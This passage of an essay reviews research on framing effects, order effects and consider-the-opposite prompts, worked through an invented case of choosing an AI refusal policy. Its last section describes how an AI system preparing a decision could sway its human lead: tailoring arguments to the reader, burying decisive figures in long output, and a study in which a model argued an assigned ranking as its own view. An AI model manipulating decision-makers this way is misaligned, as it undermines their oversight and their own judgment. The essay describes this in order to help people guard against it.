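| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

Framing influenced doctors at least as much as patients. The researchers treated the answers of people who saw all the information as the best available approximation to what people really value. People who saw only the death rates gave similar answers, so the researchers concluded that death rates are the least biased single format.

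That yardstick is open to doubt. The average of the three single formats is 71.3% for doctors and 69.3% for patients, which is also very close to the fully informed groups' answers. So the surveys can't show whether the death rates determined people's answers or people roughly averaged everything they read. If they averaged, the "fully informed" answer depends on which formats the researchers included. Leaving out the relative figure, which was by far the most persuasive, might have lowered it to about 60%. Someone who wanted the new drug approved could present all three formats as complete information and still influence the answer.

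Other studies did find that people shown both frames responded somewhere between those shown only one. Peters and colleagues, for example, told people how many patients would have side effects, how many would not, or both, and those told both rated the risk between the other two groups. Apparently, one frame does not always outweigh the other.

People may rely on whichever version makes the comparison easiest, which would explain all three cases in which one frame seemed to dominate. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, people who saw the survival curves, alone or with the others, answered questions about the data more accurately than those who saw only mortality curves. In the Chinese study, the survival version gave the five-year result directly, as 40 people against 20. The mortality version said that 50 patients die in the operation and that 10 of the 50 survivors die later, so readers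 had to add the two numbers to compare surgery's 60 deaths with radiation's 80. The version with both kinds of figure again gave the 40 and the 20. In Geneva, the difference between 4 and 6 is easier to see than the difference between 96 and 94. This explanation is a guess made after the fact, but it suggests that presenting both frames does not put them on equal terms if one of them requires the reader to do arithmetic.

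More frames also make a description harder to read. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues, 2020) reviews 28 studies, including one in which people reported more confusion after seeing four formats together than after seeing a single one. Readers also may not want balance. In another of the studies, 25 of 26 participants preferred the positive framing and one preferred a mixture.

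### Which frame comes first

Even if a description contains both frames, the reader sees one of them first. *When Good Is Stickier Than Bad* (Sparks and Ledgerwood, 2017) describes earlier experiments in which people read the disease problem in one frame and then in the other. Their attitudes changed less when the frame switched from lives lost to lives saved than when it switched the other way. People also took longer to mentally convert a negative description into a positive one than the reverse. The negative frame seemed to keep affecting people's judgments after they had read the positive one.

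Those experiments all concerned possible losses. Sparks and Ledgerwood ran five more studies that included possible gains. A shop can present customers with a possible loss by charging them 10 cents for forgetting their own bag, or a possible gain by taking 10 cents off for bringing one. Either can be framed positively or negatively, since customers may avoid or pay the fine, and get or miss the discount. For losses, the negative frame always lingered more. For gains, the positive frame lingered more, but only when the situation was new to people.

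This may explain why counter-framing moved Druckman's participants towards the options that the negative frame favours. The explanation fits the Chinese medical students less well, since they faced a loss and still ended up nearer the positive frame. The version that gave them both figures mentioned survivors before deaths, so order may have worked in the other direction. The experiments on lingering frames measured how attitudes changed between two separate readings, which differs somewhat from reading two counts in one sentence. Sparks and Ledgerwood note that the few studies of simultaneous frames found a combined effect different from the sum of the separate effects.

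A lingering frame seems to stick mainly to the thing it described. *Sticky Frames and What's in a Name* reports two experiments in which the bias towards the negative frame weakened when people moved to a different object, but not when the same object got a new name. If the lead has already read an alarming account of policy A, calling it "option 1" in the next draft will probably not help. The second frame should be on the same page as the first, so that the lead sees both before forming an impression.

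Order appears to work differently for issue frames, which stress one consideration over another. Ledgerwood and Boydstun (2017) summarise the few studies of this, including work by Chong and Druckman in which people saw opposing arguments at different times. People tended to respond to the frame they had seen most recently, unless repetition or something else had fixed the earlier one in their minds. A preparer who wanted to steer the lead could therefore describe the outcomes negatively at the start and keep their preferred argument for the morning of the decision. Giving the lead all the descriptions and arguments at once would make both tactics harder.

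### Competing arguments of unequal strength

Everyone can agree on the counterpart to an equivalency frame, since "stops 96 of 100" can only become "lets through 4 of 100". An issue frame has many possible counterparts. If the case for policy A opens with a misuse scandal, the reply could mention nurses, novelists, security researchers, or the annoyance of arguing with a chatbot, and whoever chooses the reply decides how strong the opposing case will be.

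Amsalem and Zoizner, in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing. When people also saw a competing frame, framing still had an average effect of d = 0.18, or about 7 percentage points on an evenly split choice. That average includes contests between well-matched arguments as well as lopsided ones.

In experiments published in 2007, Chong and Druckman tested what happens when people hear a strong argument on one side and a weak one on the other. One experiment concerned a proposal to limit urban growth. The researchers first had people rate how effective various arguments were. Preserving open space was a strong argument for the proposal, and its economic cost was a strong argument against it. Doubt about whether voters were competent to decide the issue was a weak argument. When a strong argument was paired with a weak one, people's opinions followed the strong one,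 even if the weak one was repeated.

A summary can therefore give each side one paragraph and still be badly slanted. In the refusal-target example, the AI system might write a paragraph about a fraudster who used a chatbot to empty a pensioner's savings account. For balance, it might add a paragraph saying that stricter refusals "may introduce some friction for certain users", without describing anyone those refusals would harm.

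The lead's team could look for this with a stand-in panel. Suppose the fraud paragraph alone moves the panel 15 points towards policy A, and the friction paragraph moves it 2 points towards policy B. A paragraph about a nurse who could not get an answer about a child's drug dose would move it 13 points towards B. The team might conclude that it should replace the friction paragraph with the one about the nurse.

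It probably should, but not because of the match between 15 and 13. An argument can be persuasive because somebody wrote it vividly or because it is a good argument. If the fraud cases were rare and minor while the refusals regularly delayed treatment, a summary that made both arguments equally persuasive would understate the case for policy B. Making them equally persuasive amounts to deciding that they deserve equal weight, and the lead is supposed to make that judgment.

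The team can equalise the form of the descriptions without making that judgment. If one side gets a story about a person, or a total, the other should get the same, with both totals taken from the same test. Both stories should be typical cases, not the worst the preparer could find. The lead can also check that each policy's description covers every criterion on the list the lead wrote before the options arrived. If one side still sounds stronger after that, the reason may be a real difference between the policies.

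### Pictures that show both halves

A drawing of 100 figures with 4 shaded shows both what policy C stops and what it lets through, without putting either count first. *Reducing the effect of framed messages about health* (Garcia-Retamero, Cokely and Galesic, 2012) describes two studies in the United States, Germany and Spain that support the use of such displays. In one, people with good and poor number skills judged the risk of surgery, worded as the chance of surviving or of dying. In the other, a large sample of sexually active young adults read messages about sexually transmitted diseases. The wording affected people in both studies, and visual displays countered or eliminated the effect.

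This fits the finding that an inferior extra gamble lost its influence when Frederick and colleagues drew the probabilities on a wheel. But the wider evidence on medical graphics is mixed. van de Water and colleagues found that the studies varied too much to support firm conclusions, and they found no agreement on which type of graph best shows quality of life. People in one study understood words and numbers more easily than pie charts and graphs. Simple displays did better than elaborate ones. Readers were more accurate with a chart comparing two treatments than with one comparing four, and they reported the total chance of survival more accurately when the picture left out the different causes of death. A lead with thirty policies to consider should therefore narrow them down before asking for pictures.

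Pictures can also carry a frame of their own, which is easy to miss because they look so neutral. Suppose the AI system in the invented example draws two squares of equal size for each policy, one for harmful requests and one for legitimate ones, and shades the failures. Under policy A, it shades 3% of one square and 6% of the other. Alternatively, it could draw one dot for every request in the test, 10,100 in all, and shade the failures there. The total shading would be:

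| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal squares (sum of the shaded percentages) | 9 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| One dot per request (number of shaded dots) | 603 | 156 | 254 |

Policy C looks best in the squares and policy B looks best in the dots, though both drawings are accurate. In the squares, one missed harmful request takes up as much area as 100 wrongful refusals, because the test had 100 times as many legitimate requests as harmful ones. In the dots, it takes up the same area as one wrongful refusal. A reader who judges by the amount of shading therefore unknowingly treats a missed harmful request as 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal in the squares, and as equally bad in the dots. The lead in the example had written down 200 times as bad. The designer could avoid this by using separate colours and telling readers not to add the areas up, though it is doubtful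 that many readers could follow that advice.

### Writing up policies A, B and C

For each kind of request, the preparer should first state both counts for every option out of the same total. For policy C, the preparer would write, "Of 100 harmful requests, it stops 96 and lets through 4. Of 10,000 legitimate requests, it answers 9,750 and wrongly refuses 250." The other two policies get the same two sentences with their own numbers. The claim "policy A halves the number of harmful requests that get through" is true compared with policy B, but it gives only a relative change, as does "deaths fall by a third", the most slanted of the Geneva formats. The preparer can leave it out, since the counts already show that policy A lets through 3 harmful requests and policy B lets through 6.

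The base should also match the situation in which the policy will operate. If real traffic in the example again holds ten times as many legitimate requests as the test, the three policies compare as follows:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped / let through, of 100 | 97 / 3 | 94 / 6 | 96 / 4 |
| Legitimate requests answered / refused, of 10,000 | 9,400 / 600 | 9,850 / 150 | 9,750 / 250 |
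| Total cost at a rate of 200, test mix | 1,200 | 1,350 | 1,050 |
| Legitimate requests answered / refused, of 100,000 | 94,000 / 6,000 | 98,500 / 1,500 | 97,500 / 2,500 |
| Total cost at a rate of 200, real mix | 6,600 | 2,700 | 3,300 |

A lead whose exchange rate is 200 should choose policy C with the test mix but policy B with the real mix. A description can give both halves of every figure and still point to the wrong policy if the figures come from the wrong mix, and rewording it would not reveal the error.

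The background to the decision needs both counts too. Experiments on a range of social problems found that people judge a problem more serious, and more deserving of government attention, when they read how many people suffer from it than when they read how many do not. People supported the proposed policies equally whether the policies were described as reducing the bad outcomes or increasing the good ones. So a preparer who describes the three policies carefully could still influence the lead through the opening paragraph. With the real mix of requests, that paragraph should say that about 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and 999 are legitimate.

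The preparer should then decide at random, for example by tossing a coin, whether the successes or the failures come first, and must use the same order for every policy and for both kinds of request. Otherwise the summary could lead with whichever pairing favours policy A. A second random draw can set the order of the policies. Randomising prevents the preparer from choosing the direction of the order effect, and means that an organisation making many such decisions will not be biased in the same direction every time. It does not remove the effect on a single reader, who still sees one count before the other.

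A committee can do better by showing half its members the successes first and the other half the failures first, then having them discuss the choice. This resembles the mixed groups in Druckman's experiment, but each of his participants had seen only one frame. The benefit is likely to be smaller for people who have already seen both.

Finally, someone other than the preparer should write the second frame. People tend to describe the option they prefer by its successes, so a preparer who favours policy A may unintentionally write a weak case for policy B. This matters for the prose around the counts but hardly for the counts themselves. In the example, the second author could be a colleague who handles complaints from wrongly refused users, or an independently trained model. Either should work from the test results and not from the first author's text, because replying to the fraud story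 would mean accepting that fraud is the main issue. Nobody seems to have tested whether a separate author reduces the frame gap, so this step is inferred from how people choose their words.

The lead can then compare the finished descriptions with the exchange rate they wrote down at the start. If the test mix is the right one and the lead's range was 160 to 300, policy C is best at every value in that range. If the lead still feels drawn to policy B after reading about the nurse, either the story is influencing them more than it should or the written range was too high. Before changing the range, the lead should reread the page with the counts in the opposite order and record why the nurse's case was not already counted among the 250 refusals in policy C's total.

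## Asking decision-makers to consider the opposite

Suppose the research lead in the invented refusal-target example has written down an exchange rate, collected three policies and read both counts for each, and now leans towards policy C. In response to a consider-the-opposite prompt, the lead thinks of reasons why that leaning may be wrong. This takes a few minutes and needs no second model or stand-in panel, so it is probably the easiest of the remedies to use. It has a good record against biases in numerical estimates, but the evidence that it works against framing is much weaker.

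### How a first impression gathers support

People asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks may think of a Mercedes or a BMW, which costs even more. Those examples are still fresh in their minds when they have to estimate the average price, so they name a high one. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) uses this example to explain selective accessibility, the idea that people test a possibility by recalling whatever fits it, then base their judgment on what they have just recalled. A consider-the-opposite prompt is supposed to make people recall reasons against that possibility too.

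*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports the founding experiments. One examined how people assess new evidence about the death penalty, which they tend to accept more readily when it supports their own view. The other examined how people test an impression of somebody's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite, or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Most people probably think they are already being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

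### Estimates pulled towards a number

The best evidence for the prompt comes from anchoring, in which a number that people saw earlier pulls their estimates towards it. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The typical guess was 45% among people who saw the wheel stop at 65 and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10. Anchoring is stronger than most framing effects. *50 Years of Anchoring* pools 2,603 results and puts the average difference between estimates made after high and low numbers at d = 0.82, which falls only slightly after correcting for missing studies.

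Mussweiler and colleagues tried the prompt on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought in a ten-year-old Opel and said he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks or, in other cases, about 5,000. He told half of the experts that a friend considered this price too low (or too high) and asked them, "What would you say argues against this price?" Each expert then valued the car.

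Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, ran a much larger test online with 1,221 British public managers and employees. In one task, participants set a maximum number of days for answering citizens' emails, after considering whether it should be higher or lower than 2 days (or 90). In the other, they rated a subordinate whose rating the year before had been 51 out of 100 (or 91). Half of the participants first had to list two reasons why the number they had seen might be wrong, such as why 90 days might be too long. The prompt had these effects in the two studies:

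| | Value of the car (marks) | Days to answer an email | Performance rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers people saw | 2,800 or 5,000 | 2 or 90 | 51 or 91 |
| Gap between the groups, no prompt | 1,043 | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| Gap with the prompt | 347 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| Proportional reduction in the gap | 67% | 31% | 47% |
| Shift in the average | −85 | −1.6 | −2.3 |

The prompt removed between a third and two-thirds of the gap and moved the averages only a little. The car figures are less reliable, because each group had only 15 experts and the friend's opinion was itself evidence about the price. The British study had about 300 people in each group and didn't give them a friend's opinion. One of its tasks also comes close to a normative decision, since the right deadline for answering an email depends on how one weighs the citizen's time against the official's. But the scenarios were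 short and fictional, and the results were uneven. Among employees who had seen 90 days, the prompt lowered the average limit from 25.8 days to 19.5, but among managers it lowered it only from 18.8 to 18.0.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which tested 1,968 people under a plan registered in advance, also found that debiasing reduced anchoring. However, its results as a whole fitted selective accessibility poorly and were more consistent with an older theory, in which people start from the number they saw, adjust away from it and stop too soon. That theory implies that people with less time to adjust should stay closer to the number, but Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants. The prompt evidently reduces anchoring, but nobody has established why, so it is hard to predict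 where else it will work.

### Which way the arguments push

A second experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues suggests that part of the effect arises simply because listing arguments moves estimates in the direction argued. They asked 31 students to estimate the chances of political events, such as Chancellor Kohl winning the next German election, after comparing each chance with 20% or 80%. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, and others listed three that it would not. Arguments in favour raised the estimates by about half a standard deviation, and arguments against lowered them by about as much, whichever number the students had seen. The gap between estimates made after seeing 20% and those made after seeing 80% did not change significantly, though 31 people are too few to rule out a change.

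Listing arguments may therefore just push people towards whatever the arguments support. The gap closed in the car experiment because the experimenter knew which price each expert had heard and always asked for arguments against that price. Nobody has that knowledge when an AI system prepares a real decision. If every research lead had to list two reasons why policy A is too strict, both those who had read a summary favouring A and those who had read one favouring B would move towards B. The gap between the two groups might stay the same while the average shifted.

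A prompt that asks leads to argue against whichever option they prefer avoids some of this. But a preference is not proof of bias. Mussweiler and colleagues note that correcting for an influence that never existed can spoil an accurate judgment, and a lead who prefers policy C for good reasons could be talked out of it in the same way.

### From anchors to frames

The success of asking people to consider the opposite against anchoring is weak evidence that it will work against framing, because an anchor is easier to dispute than a frame. A mechanic can argue that 5,000 marks is too much for an old Opel, but the sentence "policy A stops 97 of 100 harmful requests" is true and gives a decision-maker nothing to dispute.

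In the most encouraging direct test, *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues, 2008), 102 students read three stories about choosing a medical treatment. Some listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before they chose. Framing affected the other students' choices in two of the three stories, but in those two it had no significant effect on the students who made lists. Some effect may have remained, because if the students were spread evenly, only about 25 of those who made lists read each frame, and a test that small would usually miss a gap of 20 percentage points.

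Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, tried the same method on 63 students and 61 people aged 65 to 98. They chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer after reading how many patients survive or how many die. The figures came as running totals, as separate figures for each period, or with life expectancies. Participants who did not list advantages and disadvantages answered unrelated questions about matters such as stress and dental care, so that both groups did a similar amount of work. The frame gaps, in percentage points, were as follows:

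| | Students, no list | Students, list | Older adults, no list | Older adults, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running totals | 38 | 22 | −1 | 45 |
| Figures for each period | 38 | 17 | 43 | 40 |
| Life expectancy | 6 | 18 | 23 | 17 |

Woodhead concluded that the lists worked for the students but not for the older adults. The figures can't support either half of that conclusion, because each gap compares two groups of about 15 people, and the lists could have helped both age groups or neither. The margin of error is roughly 47 points for the students' drop from 38 points to 22, and roughly 49 points for the older adults' apparent rise from zero to 45.

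Woodhead's observations of what people wrote are more useful. Many of the older participants ignored the figures in the story and cited what friends and relatives had told them, such as that a neighbour had found radiation very painful. Asking people for advantages and disadvantages does not ensure that they reconsider what they have just read.

### Thinking harder inside one frame

Asking people to justify their choices did not reduce framing effects in LeBoeuf and Shafir's (2003) *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*. They tested 365 Princeton students with seven framing problems and asked half of the students to "briefly tell us the rationale behind your choice". All seven problems produced framing effects. In the disease problem, 28% chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 68% when they read about deaths. Students who enjoy hard thinking were as susceptible as those who don't,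 which suggests that framing doesn't affect only careless readers.

Earlier results had been mixed. LeBoeuf and Shafir describe an experiment by Miller and Fagley in which framing affected only people who gave no rationale, but even among those people, several well-established framing effects did not appear. In another experiment, by Sieck and Yates, writing a justification weakened the framing effect in the disease problem only after people had spent 50 minutes on a problem. Mandel and Kapler (2018) add in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* that studies linking a deliberate thinking style to weaker framing effects have tended to find only a small link, and that several had flawed methods.

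More thought may even strengthen framing effects. In *More Thought*, Igou and Bless ran three studies with problems like the disease problem and found larger framing effects when people spent more time on them. This is probably because short problems leave a lot out, and people use the frame to fill in the rest. *On undesirable consequences of thinking* (2007) supports this explanation, since extra effort did not increase the effect when the context left less to fill in.

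The second study by LeBoeuf and Shafir helps explain when thinking reduces framing effects. This time each person answered both versions of a problem. The students who enjoyed thinking responded to the first version much as everyone else did, but their two answers agreed more often. Someone who has read only that 400 people will die can think hard about those deaths without noticing that the same programme saves 200. With both descriptions, a careful reader can see that they match. Some of the agreement may be superficial, because people who recognise the problem can repeat their first answer.

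Listing disadvantages might work better than writing a justification, possibly because it leads people to restate the outcome in the missing frame. Someone who reads that 90 in 100 patients survive surgery can justify choosing it by repeating that figure, but to name a disadvantage they may have to work out that 10 in 100 die. If that is how the lists help, an AI system can provide most of the benefit by giving both counts itself.

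The prompt would then be most useful against issue frames, since a lead who looks for reasons against policy A might think of a nurse whom the summary left out. This use is plausible, but the experiments with lists did not test it because they dealt with reworded survival figures.

### Warnings and training

A warning takes even less effort than a prompt, but warnings have worked poorly in experiments on other biases. Mussweiler and colleagues describe work by Wilson and others in which telling people about anchoring, and which way it would distort their estimates, did not reduce it. A warning also failed to reduce hindsight bias, the tendency after learning an outcome to overestimate how well one could have predicted it. In an experiment that Woodhead describes, Fischhoff gave people difficult questions with the correct answers circled and asked them to respond as if they hadn't seen the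 answers. People who had read about hindsight bias showed as much of it as those who had not. In another experiment, neuropsychologists showed less hindsight bias when they gave one reason for each possible diagnosis before judging how likely each one was.

To act on a warning, people have to know which way the framing has pushed them and how far, and they usually know neither. They also tend to think the warning applies to somebody else. A warning that "wording may influence your choice" still leaves the reader to find another way of describing policy A. The earlier finding that people could notice what a sentence implied and accept it anyway is another reason not to rely on warnings.

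Training people to avoid cognitive biases does somewhat better. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The average improvement across the 41 studies they could pool was 0.26 standard deviations, and the true figure is probably between 0.14 and 0.39. If half of untrained people got a question wrong, an improvement of 0.26 would mean that about 40% of trained people got it wrong. All 54 trials had an unclear or high risk of bias, and the review could not establish whether the benefit carries over from the classroom to real decisions.

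One study, *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), did test professionals. It trained 71 analysts who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government, along with 118 master's students. In a 40-minute session, participants learned about common biases and worked through a business case based on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Afterwards, both groups were less inclined to look only for evidence that would confirm a hypothesis, but they still did so on more than a third of the test items. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. It also didn't measure framing. Training like this may help a lead understand why a prompt is worth answering, but it doesn't replace the prompt.

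### When people look for too many reasons

It seems natural to suppose that if two reasons against a leaning are good, ten must be better. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found the opposite in a study of hindsight bias. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of them learned who had won, and some then listed two or ten ways in which the other side could have won. All of them estimated how likely the winner's victory would have seemed without knowledge of the result:

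| | Estimated chance of the actual outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew it, listed 2 alternatives | 54% |
| Knew it, listed 10 alternatives | 68% |

Students who had to list ten alternatives found it hard, and apparently concluded from the difficulty that the other side had never had much of a chance. The difficulty influenced their judgment more than the content of their lists did, even though they thought of nearly nine alternatives on average. Listing two alternatives did no harm, but the evidence that it helped is weaker than people sometimes assume, because the fall from 58% to 54% was too small to distinguish from chance in groups of about 20.

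People can also blame the difficulty of thinking of alternatives on their own lack of knowledge. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants listed 4 or 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 American presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, except among people who explained the difficulty this way. A research lead who has never worked in a hospital may struggle to think of reasons why refusing questions about drug doses does harm. That difficulty is weak evidence of how much harm the refusals do, so the lead should ask a nurse.

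Nagtegaal and colleagues chose to ask for two reasons partly because of the Gurkha experiment. They also asked six academics and public employees for three, and were told that the first two were easy but the third was harder. Two is a sensible default, though a specialist may be able to give more.

### A weak prompt and a strong one

In the invented refusal-target example, the form the lead signs might end with "Before you confirm policy C, please make sure that you have been objective and have considered all perspectives." A lead who feels objective after reading this can sign without reconsidering the choice. The request is close to the instruction to be fair and unbiased, which worked less well than considering the opposite in the experiments by Lord and colleagues.

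A stronger version would read, "You are leaning towards policy C. Write down one reason why the 4 harmful requests it lets through might matter more than you assumed, and do the same for the 250 legitimate requests it refuses. For each reason, say who would be affected, what you could check, and which policy you would choose if the reason were correct."

The stronger prompt asks for reasons in both directions because policy C has no single opposite. Policy A is stricter and policy B is more lenient, so a prompt that mentioned only the missed harmful requests would push the lead towards A. The drawback is that, according to Nagtegaal and colleagues, earlier research found that people correct more for an anchor when the prompt names the direction in which it is wrong. But in a choice between values, naming one direction means deciding for the lead which error to worry about.

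Suppose the lead's written exchange rate is 200. The lead answers, still in the invented example, that the four missed requests might all belong to one kind of fraud that many others would copy, which would double the rate to 400. The lead also writes that many of the people refused might be nurses. If that made every wrongful refusal twice as bad, it would have the same effect on the ranking as halving the rate to 100. The total costs are:

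| Exchange rate | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 750 | 650 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 1,350 | 1,050 |
| 400 | 1,800 | 2,550 | 1,850 |

The worry about nurses doesn't change the decision, because policy C is still the best at a rate of 100. The worry about fraud does, because policy A is narrowly better at a rate of 400. The lead should therefore read the four missed requests before signing. If the requests have nothing in common, the lead can choose policy C with the original rate. If they belong to one fraud, the lead should record the new rate as an amendment, with the reason.

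The prompt should not mention that policy C stops being the best choice above a rate of 350 or below 50. These numbers could anchor the lead's own rate, so the preparer should show them only after the lead has written the reasons.

The best time for this prompt is after the lead has read both counts for every policy but before they tell anyone their choice, since people may defend a position more stubbornly once others know about it. A similar prompt could help earlier, when the lead sets the exchange rate. If a colleague has already suggested "about 500", the lead can write down one reason why 500 may be too high and one why it may be too low before choosing a number. This situation is the closest to the anchoring experiments, which provide the strongest evidence for the prompt. It is better still if nobody suggests a number before the lead writes one down.

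### How the prompt becomes a formality

The people in these experiments saw the prompt in a single session, but an organisation might attach it to every decision. By the thirtieth policy, the lead in the invented example might write "may cause friction for some users" without thinking about it, or decide first and ask an assistant to fill in the reasons. The prompt would then make the choice look scrutinised when nobody had reconsidered it.

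Making people justify their reasons to a superior could lead to worse decisions. Nagtegaal and colleagues note that writing reasons down may make people feel accountable, which can itself affect what they decide, and they cite research in which politicians who had to justify themselves made less informed decisions. A lead who expects a manager to read the form may pick the reasons that are easiest to defend. A colleague with no authority over the lead would be a better reader, and could ask whether each reason is specific to this decision and whether anyone checked it.

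The organisation can also count how often the prompt changes a decision. For a trial period, leads would privately note their leaning before answering the prompt and their choice afterwards. If the prompt normally changed one decision in ten, the chance of seeing no changes in 50 decisions would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If it normally changed one in twenty, the chance would be about 8%. A run of 50 unchanged decisions would suggest that the prompt rarely matters, either because the leanings were sound or because people had stopped thinking about their answers. Reading a few of the answers should show which. The count can't show that the prompt improves decisions, because a changed choice may be no better than the original leaning.

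Using the prompt less often would probably help. If every value in the lead's written range favours the same policy and the figures are sound, two more reasons are unlikely to change the choice. The organisation could save the prompt for decisions where the range includes a break-even rate, or where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

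## Whether the remedies hold when an AI prepares the decision

In a typical framing experiment, a researcher writes two descriptions of a choice and shows each participant one. The AI system in the invented refusal-target example has more ways to influence the research lead. It can tailor its text to the lead, opening with the nurse if the lead once worked in a hospital or with a fraud victim if the lead once worked in a bank. Its developers may have trained it on people's ratings, which would favour text that readers like. It can also write more than anybody can check. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI output gets harder to review as it becomes longer and more procedural. If one page of a 50-page appendix contains a figure that would reverse the decision, a lead who reads ten pages at random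 has a one-in-five chance of seeing it.

The lead may also ask the same system to run the remedy. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles that people give language models in decisions, describes systems that ask the decision-maker guiding questions to encourage deliberation. A system that wrote both the options and the questions could leave the same consideration out of both.

### Advice written for one reader

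The most relevant experiment on tailored advice used a choice with no right answer. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The researchers assigned the model one of the six possible rankings in rotation and told it to argue for that ranking as its own judgment. The model used the same evidence and the same sequence of arguments with every participant. It also tied its arguments to the job, income, household and values of half the participants and, independently, matched its tone to the personality of half.

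When the model tailored its arguments, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Tailoring also doubled the odds of a larger move towards the model's ranking. Matching the tone had no reliable effect. Participants noticed the tailored arguments and said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the model as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. A lead who watches for signs of excessive trust in the system could therefore miss this kind of influence.

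Tailoring changed how people ranked the companies, but not how likely they said they were to invest in each. It may mainly have affected the order of companies that people found about equally attractive. The policies in a normative decision are often closely matched too.

Tailoring also weakens testing with a stand-in panel, which works well for fixed text. The panel can show whether a summary pushes readers towards policy A, but only if the lead then reads exactly the same summary. If the system rewrites it for the lead, or answers the lead's questions in a chat, the panel hasn't tested what the lead reads.

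A demanding conversation can make people easier to influence. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) gave 1,648 people six choice problems through a chatbot. Before choosing, some people answered easy yes-or-no questions on topics such as music, while others had to keep track of four artists, most of them described only by comparison with earlier ones. Both framing and a preference for the status quo affected people's choices, and the harder conversation strengthened some of these effects but not others. The lead would be wise to make value judgments at the start of a session, before working through the details of the test results.

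Merely telling people that an AI system has predicted their choice can change what they choose. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four studies with 1,305 people. In the main task, participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first box held a dollar. The researchers told participants that the second held three dollars if an AI system had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise, and that nothing they did now could change its contents. Taking both boxes therefore always paid a dollar more. Yet 41% to 45% of participants took only the second box, compared with 15% to 26% when a random device had filled it. After five wrong predictions in a row, 30.6% still did so.

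Naito and Shirado do not call this irrational, since people who treat their own choice as evidence of what was predicted have a reason to leave the dollar. In written scenarios about things like a job interview, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI. The prediction affected the reward in all of these tasks but does not in the choice between policies A, B and C, so the effect there could be much smaller. Still, a preparer loses nothing by leaving out sentences such as "Your past decisions suggest that you will choose policy A."

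### How summaries change their sources

The lead will often read a summary instead of the original documents. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' summaries of product reviews and broadcast interviews with the originals. The summaries changed the sentiment in 21.86% of cases, for example from positive to neutral. The models, which included GPT-3.5-turbo, were small or old even then, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

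In a larger audit, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles by the AI features in three web browsers now in use. The summaries were more neutral than the original for 30.8% of politically slanted articles and 56.1% of angry ones. They added a slant for only 2.6% of neutral articles. They toned down 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans and 22.6% of articles hostile to them. Xia and colleagues suggest that this difference may reflect how the writers expressed their views.

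Making a text more neutral still changes its frame. That helps readers when the original exaggerates, but it misleads them when the alarm is justified. In the invented example, the system might have 40 complaints from health workers, some of them angry because a patient waited hours for a dose. A summary that mentions "concerns about response quality" would be calm and accurate, but the lead would not learn why the workers were angry.

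Plain errors are less common. On average, 2.5% of a summary's sentences contradicted the article, and another 14.7% were neither supported nor contradicted by it. For ten-sentence summaries, the first figure means about one contradictory sentence in every four summaries.

An AI summary can sway people more when they read it before the source material. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after four of the reviews themselves. People rated their attitude to the product on a five-point scale after each step. The summary moved ratings in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came first and about 0.4 points when it came second. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. The researchers had made each summary wholly positive or wholly negative, so a milder one would probably have had less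 effect.

Participants also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. The summary influenced them more than the reviews did in over a quarter of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%. As an easy precaution, the lead can read a few randomly chosen complaints and refused requests before opening the summary.

### Models respond to frames too

The lead's wording can also influence the system, often unintentionally. If the lead asks "How many harmful requests would policy B let through?", the phrasing may affect the system's recommendation, which then looks like independent support for the lead's worry.

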